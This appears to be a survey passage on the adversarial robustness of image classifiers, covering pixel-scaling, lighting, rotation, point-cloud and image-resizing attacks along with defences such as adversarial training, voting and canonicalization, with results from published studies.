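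Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial Ink*, work with the relative changes $v_i = s_i - 1$ instead of logarithms. They approximate the network near the current image by a linear function, solve for the smallest $v$ that produces a chosen wrong label, move a tenth of the way there and repeat about 30 times. Minimizing the largest $|v_i|$ corresponds to elementwise scaling. But the largest $|v_i|$ is the same whether one pixel changes by 20% or a thousand do, and large areas of ink visibly turned grey. They got less conspicuous results by minimizing the ℓ2 length of the change, which also left the background unchanged.

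### Ink, exposure and lighting

Few experiments have tested elementwise scaling. Most published attacks either allow factors far from one or force neighbouring factors to be similar, so there is hardly any evidence on how often a classifier fails when an attacker can choose each factor freely between, say, 0.9 and 1.1.

Beerens and Higham come closest. They attacked small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which the background is exactly zero, so multiplication changes only the ink. They searched for the smallest change that caused a misclassification, without requiring factors near one. Across 900 attacks on 100 images, the ink-only attack typically needed a larger ℓ2 change than an unrestricted one. It also tended to cause different mistakes, because it mostly removes ink. For a 9, the easiest wrong label was 4 in 63% of cases, against 23% for the unrestricted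 attack, probably because a 9 without the top of its loop resembles a 4. A more accurate convolutional network was harder to fool with unrestricted changes, but most images remained just as vulnerable to changes in the ink.

Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery*, attacked networks that grade eye disease from photographs of the retina. They made brighter and darker copies of each photograph by multiplying it by $2^{e_k}$ for several values of $e_k$, and blended the copies with a separate set of weights at each pixel. The simplest version of this blend is elementwise scaling in disguise, since it multiplies pixel $i$ by

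$$s_i = \sum_k W_{k,i}\,2^{e_k},$$

where $W_{k,i}$ is the weight of copy $k$ at that pixel. This version fooled each of three networks every time. Images made to fool one of them, ResNet50, also fooled the other two in about 45% of cases, compared with about 15% for a standard iterative additive attack. However, the weights only had to sum to one at each pixel, which does not keep $s_i$ near one.

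Smoother versions of these attacks were more realistic but often weaker. When Cheng and colleagues blended the copies at several levels of detail to avoid noisy patterns, the attack still succeeded at least 98% of the time on the network it targeted, but only about 10% of the time on the others. They recovered much of the lost success rate by also mixing each pixel with its neighbours, though the attack is then no longer elementwise scaling.

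Tian and colleagues modeled the logarithm of the bias field as a polynomial in the pixel's position, and they could also warp that position slightly. Their attack succeeded 39% of the time on ResNet50, while most additive attacks reached 100%. It transferred better, fooling two other networks 8% and 14% of the time, compared with about 1% at most for the additive attacks. When they dropped the polynomial's constant term, which controls overall brightness, and the terms that vary in only one direction, success on ResNet50 fell only from 38% to 37%. The attack therefore seems to rely more on uneven brightness than on making the whole X-ray lighter or darker.

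Recent work has moved from multiplying pixels to simulating light. *When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) places three virtual lamps in a photograph. Each lamp has a position, a brightness and a radius, so the attacker controls only 12 numbers in total. A generative image model then relights the scene. The attack cannot use gradients through this model, so it runs an evolutionary search that tries 20 lighting set-ups at a time for up to 200 rounds.

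On 300 photographs of everyday objects, the attack cut the accuracy of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, from 97% to 46%. Random lamps cut it to 71%, so relighting itself caused about half of the drop. The accuracy of a larger model, EVA-CLIP, fell only from 98% to 84%. In the same tests, an earlier attack with artificial shadows reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy to 84%, and one with natural light reduced it to 94%.

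These results are weak evidence about elementwise scaling, because the generative model redraws the picture and can alter details that no lamp would change. The changes were also noticeable. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate naturalness on a four-point scale, and the average rating fell from 3.65 to 2.11. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) continues this line of work with lighting that an attacker could set up in the real world.

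Multiplicative changes also arise without an attacker. Radar images contain speckle, a grainy pattern that *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) describes as multiplicative and correlated between neighbouring pixels. *A Tunable Despeckling Neural Network Stabilized via Diffusion Equation* (2024) uses adversarial examples to imitate extreme radar data, but its aim is to remove speckle. In work on sensor gain, *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation* deals with faults, and Maruyama drew the gains for the phone sensors at random. Random factors are a much milder test than chosen ones. In the linear case, the effects of independent random factors mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses factors so that every term moves the score in the same direction.

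### One common factor

If the attacker must multiply every value by the same positive number, some networks are completely immune. Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, prove this for networks that use ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and have no biases, the constants that most networks add in each layer. For a weight matrix $W$ and any $s > 0$,

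$$W(sx) = s\,Wx, \qquad \text{ReLU}(su) = s\,\text{ReLU}(u).$$

The factor passes through every layer unchanged and multiplies every label's final score, so the label with the highest score stays the same.

The argument fails for networks with biases because $W(sx) + b$ does not equal $s(Wx + b)$. Suppose that one label has the score $x$ and another has a constant score of 0.5. At $x = 0.52$ the first label has the higher score, but multiplying $x$ by 0.95 lowers that score to 0.494, which is below 0.5. Batch normalization, a common layer that subtracts an average, causes the same problem, so Geng and colleagues had to remove or replace it. Subtracting a mean from the image beforehand or capping values that exceed the maximum would also void the guarantee for the raw pixels.

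Removing biases to make a network immune to scaling reduced accuracy only slightly in experiments by Geng and colleagues. On ImageNet, a network with biases classified 75.4% of normal images correctly and one without biases 73.8%. When every pixel was multiplied by 0.1, the network with biases fell to 47.3%, while the one without stayed at 73.8%. Their mildest dimming used a factor of 0.25, so the experiments don't show how much biases matter for factors near one.

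The guarantee also fails when the factors can differ. The classifier with $w = (1,-1)$ has no bias, so multiplying both inputs by the same positive factor cannot change its label, but multiplying one by 0.95 and the other by 1.05 changed it.

### Training on multiplied inputs

Yang and Ji (2019), in *Learning with Multiplicative Perturbations*, brought multiplication into adversarial training. They multiply each image by a mask that keeps a pixel (1) or erases it (0), so their factors are not confined to values near one. They propose two methods: xAT, based on ordinary adversarial training, and xVAT, based on virtual adversarial training (VAT). VAT searches for the additive noise that most changes the model's own prediction, so it can also learn from unlabelled images.

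A small generator network produces the masks. It has a single layer with one 3 × 3 filter and computes for each pixel how likely the mask is to keep it. Training pushes the generator to maximize

$$D\big[p(y\mid x),\; p(y\mid x\circ z)\big] + \lambda\|z\|_0,$$

where $z$ is the mask, $D$ measures how much the prediction changes and $\|z\|_0$ counts the pixels that survive. Without the second term, the generator could simply erase the whole image. Gradients can't pass through a hard choice between 0 and 1, so Yang and Ji sample from a smooth approximation that also allows values in between. The classifier meanwhile learns to give the same prediction with and without the mask. For MNIST, they shifted the pixel values to run from −0.5 to 0.5, since a mask would otherwise have no effect on the black background.

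They tested the methods on MNIST, on house numbers photographed from the street (SVHN), and on two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 categories (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). With labels for only some of the training images, the results were:

| Data | Accuracy, VAT | Accuracy, xVAT | Seconds per training pass, VAT | Seconds per training pass, xVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.64% | 97.82% | 4.31 | 4.33 |
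| SVHN | 94.23% | 94.22% | 54.3 | 35.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.18% | 86.59% | 51.3 | 33.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.71% | 61.76% | 51.5 | 34.4 |

With all labels available, xAT and xVAT scored slightly lower than their additive counterparts on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but slightly higher on CIFAR-100, where xVAT reached 75.30% and VAT reached 75.02%.

Yang and Ji report a speed gain of about 30%, because their method skips the extra pass through the full classifier that VAT needs to find its noise. Their generator is tiny and trains at the same time as the classifier. There was no gain on MNIST, where the classifier is also small.

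All of these accuracies are for unaltered images. Yang and Ji suggest that their training can make networks more robust, but they did not measure accuracy under any attack, including elementwise scaling. Their results support using multiplicative masks to improve ordinary accuracy when labels are scarce.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation*, used factors closer to one to train a network that outlines the heart muscle in magnetic resonance scans. During training, they searched for a damaging bias field by adjusting the logarithms of the factors at a 4 × 4 grid of points, interpolating smoothly between the points and keeping every factor between 0.7 and 1.3. With labelled scans from only one patient, the overlap between the predicted and true outlines (1 is perfect) rose from 0.56 to 0.65, while VAT's additive noise raised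 it only to 0.57. With three patients, the gain shrank to 0.03. These scores, too, come from scans that no attacker had altered.

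## Small rotations of images and point clouds

In 2017 Engstrom and colleagues ran the most thorough experiments on attacks that slightly rotate and shift a picture.

### How software turns a picture

The attacker chooses three numbers: an angle $\theta$ and a shift of $\delta_u$ pixels horizontally and $\delta_v$ vertically. Each pixel turns about the centre by $\theta$ and then moves by the shift. The new positions rarely fall exactly on the pixel grid, so software usually works backwards. For each pixel of the new picture, it undoes the shift and the rotation to find the matching position in the old picture, and then blends the four pixels around that position. If the position lies a fraction $a$ of the way from column $i$ to the next and a fraction $b$ of the way from row $j$ to the next, bilinear interpolation gives the value

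$$(1-a)(1-b)\,x_{i,j} + a(1-b)\,x_{i+1,j} + (1-a)b\,x_{i,j+1} + ab\,x_{i+1,j+1}.$$

This is why a 6° turn dims the white dot to about 0.9. The new pixel at (10, 1) takes its value from about (10.05, −0.05) in the original image, so the dot at (10, 0) has a weight of about 0.95 × 0.95 in the blend.

Rotating a square image by 30° leaves about 15% of the frame with no source pixels and moves an equal share of the original out of the frame. Engstrom and colleagues filled the empty corners with black.

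The attacker can compute how the loss $\ell$ responds to the angle by adding up the effects of all the pixels:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x'_i}\,\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial\theta}.$$

The shifts work the same way. For a given image, the loss therefore depends only on the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. With the shifts fixed, one can plot the loss against the angle.

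### Searching for the worst turn

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of roughly 10% of the picture's width and height. That meant 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet. They compared three attacks:

- The gradient attack starts from a random rotation and shift and takes 200 small steps that raise the loss.
- Grid search tries 31 angles with 5 shifts in each direction, which makes 775 combinations.
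- Worst-of-$k$ tries $k$ random combinations and keeps the most damaging one.

Only the gradient attack needs access to the network's internals. The table shows the accuracy of networks with standard training, and their accuracy after a single random rotation and shift.

| Data | Unaltered | One random change | Gradient attack | Worst of 10 | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
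| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

The MNIST results are for a small convolutional network and the photograph results are for residual networks (ResNets), both typical of their time. The reported accuracies are upper bounds on the true worst-case accuracy, because a damaging angle may lie between two grid points. Ruling that out requires a certificate for the whole range of angles.

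On CIFAR-10, a grid search over rotations alone cut accuracy to 24.7%, and one over shifts alone cut it to 66.2%. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore came from combining the two.

Vulnerability also varied greatly between pictures. Across ten random tries, 20% of CIFAR-10 pictures were classified correctly every time. If every picture had the same 39% chance of failing after a random change, fewer than 1% would have passed all ten, so some pictures must fail at many settings and others at few.

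On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy no more than one random rotation and shift did. With additive noise, by contrast, gradient attacks reliably find inputs with a high loss. The steps were long enough to cross the whole range of angles, so limited range doesn't explain the attack's failure. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks, and for MNIST also large flat regions where the gradient gives no direction. The angles that fooled a network often formed several separate bands.

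Angular harmonics may be one reason for the many peaks. Rotating an image shifts the phase of its fifteenth harmonic by 15 times the angle, so this harmonic passes through two and a half cycles between −30° and 30°. A network that responds to such fine detail can become more and less certain several times over that range. An attacker who adds noise to 150,528 values can usually find a direction in which the loss still rises, but an attacker who can change only three numbers gets stuck much more easily.

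### Empty corners

The damage persists even when no content leaves the frame, so lost content can't explain it. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by placing each picture on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was lost, and training new networks on the padded pictures. Grid search still cut accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet.

The way the corners of a rotated picture are filled affects how robust a network appears. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on randomly rotated and shifted pictures with black corners. Under grid search, it classified 60% correctly when the corners were black and 41% when they contained a mirror image of the picture's edge. A network trained on both kinds reached 57% with black corners and 53% with mirrored ones. Anyone claiming robustness to rotation therefore has to specify how the software fills the corners.

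### Training and voting

The obvious defence is to train on randomly rotated and shifted pictures. Engstrom and colleagues also tried a form of adversarial training, in which they applied ten random combinations of rotation and shift to each training picture and trained on the version with the highest loss. They sampled at random because gradients can't find the worst combination and a full grid search at every step would be too slow. This took about six times as long as ordinary training.

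They combined this with voting when the network is in use. The system makes several copies of the incoming picture, rotates each by up to 15° and shifts it by up to 5%, and returns the most common label. The accuracies under grid search were:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Training on random changes | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Training on the worst of 10 | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |
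| Training on the worst of 10, with voting | 97.0% | 77.3% | 56.5% |

Training on rotations of up to 40°, a slightly wider range than the attacker's, raised the figures in the last row to 98.5% for MNIST and 81.5% for CIFAR-10, but did not help on ImageNet.

Random changes nearly solved the problem for handwritten digits, but on ImageNet they raised accuracy under attack by less than two percentage points and cut accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76% to 66%. Worst-of-10 training kept accuracy on unaltered photographs at 76%. Voting alone was a poor defence. On CIFAR-10, it raised the standard network's accuracy under attack only to 7.9% and lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 92.6% to 80.4%.

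Adversarial training against ℓ∞ noise did not protect against rotation. Under grid search, networks trained this way classified only 1.2% of MNIST images correctly, worse than the standard network, and 6.0% of CIFAR-10 images. When Engstrom and colleagues added ℓ∞ noise to a rotation and shift, the losses in accuracy were roughly additive. A system that faces both attacks therefore needs training against both, but some theorems show that increasing robustness to one can reduce robustness to the other.

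### The smallest change that fools a classifier

Grid search counts a classifier's errors within a fixed range of transformations. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead measures how far an image must be transformed before its predicted label changes, using combinations of shifts, rotations and scaling (zooming).

They needed a way to compare, say, a 5° turn with a shift of 2 pixels. The ℓ2 distance between the old and new pictures won't do, because it is √2 whether the white dot moves cleanly by one pixel or by ten. Fawzi and Frossard instead measured the path through all the pictures in between. For a path that leads from the original picture to the changed one as $t$ runs from 0 to 1, the length is

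$$L = \int_0^1 \Big\|\frac{d}{dt}\,I_t\Big\|_2\,dt,$$

where $I_t$ is the picture at stage $t$. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest such path. For the dot, each pixel of movement adds √2, so a shift of ten pixels has length 14.1. A picture's invariance score is the shortest distance at which the label changes, divided by the ℓ2 length of the picture. A classifier's score is the average over many pictures.

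Manitest searches a grid of possible changes to a picture, starting from the unchanged picture and moving outwards in order of distance until it reaches a change that alters the label. This finds the nearest such change on the grid, apart from small errors in the estimated distances. But the grid used steps of 9° for rotations, and the angles that change the label can form narrow bands. The search may therefore miss some of them and make a classifier look more robust than it is.

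Accuracy was a poor guide to invariance. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a two-layer network lowered the error rate only from 25.0% to 22.7% but raised the invariance score substantially. When the score was average or lower, Fawzi and Frossard could hardly see the difference between the original picture and the one that fooled the network, so half or more of the pictures probably remained fragile even for the three-layer network.

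The cost of the grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced it with a gradient method called ManiFool. At each step, it computes the change in pixel values that would most reduce the network's preference for the current label. Rotations, shifts and zooms usually can't produce exactly that change, so ManiFool picks the combination of them that comes closest:

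$$u = -J^{+}\,\nabla f(x).$$

Here $\nabla f(x)$ is the gradient of the network's score, and each column of $J$ is the rate at which the image changes with one transformation parameter. Applying the pseudoinverse $J^{+}$ to the gradient gives the parameter change whose effect on the image best matches it. ManiFool then applies a small transformation in the direction $u$ and repeats until the label changes.

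On 1,000 MNIST digits, ManiFool's scores were 1% to 9% higher than Manitest's, so it found slightly larger changes than necessary. For combinations of shift, rotation and zoom, ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per image and Manitest took 29.5.

The gradient attack by Engstrom and colleagues performed poorly, but its task differs from ManiFool's, so the results don't necessarily conflict. ManiFool starts from the unaltered image and stops when the label first changes, however large the transformation. The gradient attack starts at a random point and looks for the highest loss within fixed limits. Engstrom and colleagues also found many local maxima in the loss, which made them doubt that ManiFool comes close to the smallest transformation that changes the label. Kanbak and colleagues had checked ManiFool against Manitest only on MNIST, so their invariance scores for ImageNet networks could be much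 too high. Among those networks, deeper versions of the same design scored higher, but the 18-layer ResNet scored lower than the 16-layer VGG network, which has a different design.

Kanbak and colleagues also used ManiFool for training. One extra pass over CIFAR-10 pictures that ManiFool had altered raised a ResNet's invariance score from 1.13 to 1.78. Random changes of a similar size raised it to 1.55, and an extra pass over unaltered pictures left it at 1.10. The full procedure, with five passes, lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6%. ManiFool's advantage over random changes agrees with that of worst-of-10 training, although Kanbak and colleagues used ManiFool both to alter the training pictures and to measure the score.

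### Rotating a point cloud

A point cloud is a list of points on the surface of an object, such as a laser scanner produces, with three coordinates for each point. To rotate it, one multiplies every point by the same 3 × 3 matrix:

$$p'_i = R\,p_i.$$

The rotation matrix acts directly on the point coordinates that the classifier receives. The inverse matrix restores the original apart from rounding errors, because there is no interpolation onto a pixel grid and no points are lost outside a frame. Rotations are therefore an exact group action on point clouds but only an approximate one on images. The rotation also preserves the length of the whole input vector, as in the definition by Awasthi and colleagues, but the attacker chooses only three numbers, however many points there are.

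Classifiers for point clouds have proved very vulnerable to isometries, which are maps that preserve all distances, such as rotations and reflections. *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes a black-box attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time on ModelNet40, a collection of digital objects in 40 categories. The targets included PointNet, an early network that reads point clouds directly, and three of its successors. The attack used Thompson sampling, which tries options at random while favouring those that have worked so far. A white-box attack, which starts from an isometry and perturbs it further, succeeded more than 98% of the time. An isometry can be a large rotation, so these rates are not directly comparable with those for pictures tilted by at most 30°.

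Rotation invariance is easier to build into a classifier for point clouds than into one for images. Rotation preserves the distance between any two points ($\|Rp - Rq\| = \|p - q\|$), so a network that uses only these distances gives the same output after any rotation. However, it also gives the same output for an object and its mirror image. The alternative is to train an ordinary network on rotated examples. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) contains a benchmark that separates the effects of the two approaches. In that benchmark, robustness from training carried over to some other kinds of change but not all.

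### Equivariant networks

A network layer $f$ is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a predictable way:

$$f(g\cdot x) = \rho(g)\,f(x),$$

where $\rho(g)$ is a fixed transformation of the output for each $g$. Invariance is the special case in which the output doesn't change at all.

One can build such a layer for quarter-turns of a picture by applying each filter in four orientations. If the picture turns by 90°, the four maps of filter responses turn with it and swap places in a fixed order. The network can later take the maximum or average over all positions and orientations, which gives the same result for all four rotations of the picture. This argument covers only those four angles, so it gives no guarantee for small tilts, such as 10°, that the attacks above exploit.

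A complete network may also lack a symmetry that each of its layers has exactly. Ordinary convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts, yet shifts of at most 3 pixels cut the accuracy of the standard CIFAR-10 network from 93% to 66%. The drop is probably due partly to layers that keep only every second value and partly to image content that leaves the frame.

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* tests robustness to additive noise, not rotation. Its ten-layer CIFAR-10 network, with quarter-turn symmetry in every layer, classified 65% of images correctly under an iterative ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255.

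Most of the networks in that work combined an ordinary branch with one or two equivariant ones, so they were not equivariant as a whole. Their results on pictures with fog, blur and other damage were mixed. Under an attack of radius 0.01, an ordinary network averaged 7.3% accuracy and one with a rotation branch averaged 13.6%, but adding a branch for zooming reduced this to 3.0%. These experiments therefore don't show whether equivariant layers help against small rotations.

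### Turning the input upright first

Canonicalization leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a separate network, the corrector, that turns each image upright first. The correction need not be perfect. If the corrector's estimate of a 30° tilt is off by 2°, the classifier receives an image tilted by only 2°.

The corrector Schmidt and colleagues built in 2025 estimates rotation, zoom, shear, shift and reflection separately. It keeps the continuous ones within fixed limits, because an unrestricted corrector can learn useless changes, such as squashing the picture into a line.

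In a test on handwritten digits, the corrector processed each image before passing it to a classifier that had not been retrained. The classifier alone got 98.9% of ordinary digits right but only 53.0% of rotated ones. The corrector raised accuracy on rotated digits to 96.1% but lowered it on ordinary digits by about two points. It sometimes turned correct answers into errors. In the worst case, the digit 2, it fixed 4,510 of 4,991 errors but spoiled 372 of 4,297 correct answers.

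On photographs of moths, the corrector was only slightly more accurate than the simpler method of training on transformed pictures. For rotated, zoomed and sheared pictures of European species, accuracy was 90.2% with ordinary training, 95.1% with training on transformed pictures and 96.5% with the best version of the corrector. For species from Ecuador, the figures were 61.7%, 70.7% and 72.8%.

These figures are all averages over transformed pictures. The spoiled digits show that the corrector makes mistakes that an attacker could look for, so worst-case accuracy could be far below the average, as it was for the networks that Engstrom and colleagues tested.

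### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and respond in text. Recent work has examined whether they can tell that an image has been rotated, which is a different task from recognising what it shows.

Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, showed models photographs turned anticlockwise by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and asked them to pick the angle. They first removed pictures whose orientation is unclear even to people, such as tabletops seen from above. On a set of 50 photographs, the share of correct answers was:

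| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |

The models often confused 90° rotations with 270° rotations. When Niu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 1,000 other photographs, it learned to identify upside-down pictures about 80% of the time. But whenever its accuracy improved at 90°, it fell at 270°, and vice versa.

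Voting worked better for identifying how far a picture had been rotated. The method is to turn the picture by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, ask the model for the angle each time, subtract the extra turn and take the most common answer. For GPT-4o, an older model, this raised accuracy on pictures rotated by 270° from 21% to 86%. It takes four queries per picture and works only if the possible angles are known.

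A model may recognise an object even if it can't name the angle of rotation. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ability to recognise objects with their ability to judge rotation. The models saw pairs of pictures in which the second was a copy of either the first or a different picture, rotated by 90°, 180° or 270°. They had to name the main object from seven options or say whether rotating the first picture could produce the second. Guessing would score 50% on the rotation question.

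| Model | Object, photos | Rotation, photos | Object, sketches | Rotation, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 99.5% | 94.5% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 92.7% | 97.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 77.7% | 96.5% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 50.3% | 96.5% | 50.4% |

Qwen3-VL-8B named every object in the photographs but answered "no" to almost every question about rotation. The object scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model could have named the object from the upright picture in each pair and ignored the rotated one.

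The rotation task was much harder when Qiu and colleagues used handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare, and rotated them by 10° to 90°. GPT-5.2 got 75.6% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.9%, although both scored above 96% when the matching characters were not rotated. Part of the problem was a tendency to answer "no". After two worked examples, GPT-5.2 recognised 85% of rotated Malayalam characters, up from 34%, while its correct rejections fell only from 94% to 91%.

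There is less evidence about individual rotated images. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (Mithila, 2026) describes a few photographs that the model Gemma-3 misdescribed after rotation, in one case mistaking a person for an animal. Qiu and colleagues found that several image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers for the language model, gave similar outputs for a character and a copy rotated by up to 30°. This is mildly reassuring, but similar outputs on average don't rule out a damaging angle for a particular image.

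None of these tests searched for the worst angle, but when there are only a few angles, the averages limit what the worst case can be. GPT-5 averaged 70% over the four orientations in RotBench but got only 41% right at 90°, so it was right at all four orientations for at most 41% of the pictures. GPT-5.2 failed to recognise a turned copy in only 6 of 600 trials with photographs. Those trials used 200 photographs at three angles each, so it recognised at least 97% of the photographs at all three angles.

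No such limit follows for the angles in between. On CIFAR-10, the standard network of 2017 classified 61% of images correctly after a random rotation and shift, but only 3% when a grid search chose the rotation and shift. The same search on a vision-language model would take 775 queries per image, while a worst-of-10 attack would take ten.

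## Attacks on image resizing

Most image classifiers accept pictures of only one size. VGG19 and ResNet-50 take 224 by 224 pixels, and Inception V3 takes 299 by 299. Cameras and users supply pictures of many other sizes, so software must resize them first. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) examined sample programs for three machine-learning frameworks (Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch) and found that all of them resized images automatically. Systems with a fixed camera may also need resizing. NVIDIA's sample self-driving models took 200 by 66 pixels, and none of the cameras it recommended produced that size.

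An attacker can craft an image that shows something different once it is resized. In one example from Xiao and colleagues, people see a sheep in the large image, but the classifier receives a shrunken copy that shows a wolf. "Scaling" here means resampling an image to another size, not zooming or multiplying pixel values.

### How software shrinks an image

To compute one pixel of the small image, software places a window over the matching position in the large image and takes a weighted average of the pixels inside. The kernel is the function that sets the weights, and its width $\sigma$ is the number of pixels it spans in one direction. The reduction ratio $\beta$ is the old width divided by the new one, and neighbouring windows lie $\beta$ pixels apart. The common methods differ in their kernels:

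- Nearest-neighbour resizing copies the closest pixel.
- Bilinear resizing uses two pixels in each direction, with weights that fall in a straight line as the distance grows.
- Bicubic resizing uses four pixels in each direction, with weights from a cubic curve that dips slightly below zero at the edges.
- Area resizing gives equal weight to every pixel in a block $\beta$ pixels wide and $\beta$ pixels high.

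If the windows are narrower than the distance between them, the software never reads the pixels in the gaps. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, bound the share of pixels that it does read by

$$r \leq \frac{\sigma_h\,\sigma_v}{\beta_h\,\beta_v},$$

where $h$ and $v$ stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. For a fourfold reduction, nearest-neighbour resizing reads 1 pixel in 16 and bilinear resizing reads 4 in 16.

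An anti-aliasing filter widens the kernel as the reduction ratio grows, which closes the gaps between sampled pixels. For example, the widely used imaging library Pillow applies such a filter when it halves a row of four pixels with bilinear resizing. Xiao and colleagues give the filter's weights for the first output pixel as 3/7, 3/7, 1/7 and 0, so three of the four pixels contribute.

### A row of eight pixels

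Take a row of eight pixels that all have brightness 100, on a scale from 0 to 255. Without an anti-aliasing filter, every method shrinks the row to the two values (100, 100). Suppose an attacker wants (0, 200) instead, with the smallest possible change in ℓ2 length. The cheapest way is to change each pixel in proportion to its weight, which gives:

| Method | Weights for the first output value | Row after the change | Length of the change |
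|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 100, 100, 0, 100, 100, 100, 200, 100 | 141 |
| Bilinear | 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 100, 0, 0, 100, 100, 200, 200, 100 | 200 |
| Bicubic | −1/16, 9/16, 9/16, −1/16 | 110, 12, 12, 110, 90, 188, 188, 90 | 177 |
| Area | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 200, 200, 200, 200 | 283 |

Libraries differ in which pixel they treat as nearest and in the exact curve they use for cubic resizing. An attack on nearest-neighbour resizing leaves six of the eight pixels unchanged. For area resizing, the altered row is an enlarged copy of the target, so the attack does not hide it.

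The same calculation works in two dimensions. Let $w$ be the list of weights for one output pixel and $c$ the change that the attacker wants in its value. If the windows don't overlap and no pixel reaches the limits of the brightness scale, the smallest root-mean-square change per pixel of the large image is

$$\frac{|c|}{\beta\,\|w\|_2}.$$

For $c = 100$ and a fourfold reduction, the required change is 25 brightness levels for nearest-neighbour, 50 for bilinear, 39 for bicubic and 100 for area resizing. For an eightfold reduction, the first three figures halve and the last stays at 100. Because the weights add up to 1, $\|w\|_2$ is smallest when they are all equal, so area resizing requires the largest change among methods with separate windows.

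The number of pixels a resizing method reads is only a rough guide to its safety. At a fourfold reduction, bicubic resizing reads all 16 pixels in each block and bilinear resizing reads four, but bicubic resizing is easier to attack because it gives the central pixels more weight.

### Finding the smallest change

Xiao and colleagues turned the attack into an optimisation problem. The attacker starts with a large source image $S$ and a small target image $T$, and looks for a change $\Delta$ that solves

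$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\text{scale}(S+\Delta) - T\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon\, I_{\max},$$

where $I_{\max}$ is the highest possible pixel value. Every pixel of $S+\Delta$ must also stay between 0 and $I_{\max}$. The objective keeps the large image close to the source, and the constraint keeps every pixel of the shrunken copy close to the target. Xiao and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which allows an error of about 2.5 brightness levels.

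The problem is much easier than a search for adversarial noise against a neural network, because the common resizing methods are linear. Software usually shrinks an image first horizontally and then vertically, so one can write

$$\text{scale}(X) = L\,X\,R,$$

with two matrices $L$ and $R$ that depend only on the method and the image sizes. Minimizing a squared length under linear constraints is a convex problem, so it has no misleading local optima of the kind that trap an attacker who rotates pictures. Xiao and colleagues also split it into separate problems for single columns and rows, which makes it faster at a small cost in precision.

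They also studied a weaker attack with no source image, in which the attacker only wants the large image to differ as much as possible from its shrunken copy. The large image may look meaningless.

The attack worked on the default resizing methods of all three frameworks. Xiao and colleagues then attacked cloud services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, which kept their resizing methods and input sizes secret. Few combinations of method and size are plausible, and 150 test images covered those the researchers considered. They then altered 935 images, each 800 by 600 pixels, from 17 categories so that the shrunken copies showed a sheep. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the top answer for every image. Microsoft's service tagged more than 60% of them as sheep with a confidence above 0.9. After the researchers reported the problem, the three Chinese companies confirmed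 it and began working on a fix, and Microsoft acknowledged it.

Cropping or filtering an image before shrinking it can spoil the alignment the attack depends on, unless the attacker knows the exact steps. The attack also requires enough spare pixels and two images of compatible brightness. For example, hiding a black target in a white source leaves visible dark dots.

### Kernel width and reduction ratio

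Quiring and colleagues explained the attack with signal processing. An image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a small image has too few pixels to represent the finest ones. By the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, one can recover a signal from regular samples only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. Below that rate, different signals can produce the same samples, which is called aliasing. The attacker adds a fine pattern that coincides with the sampling positions, so it hardly shows in the large image but determines the small one.

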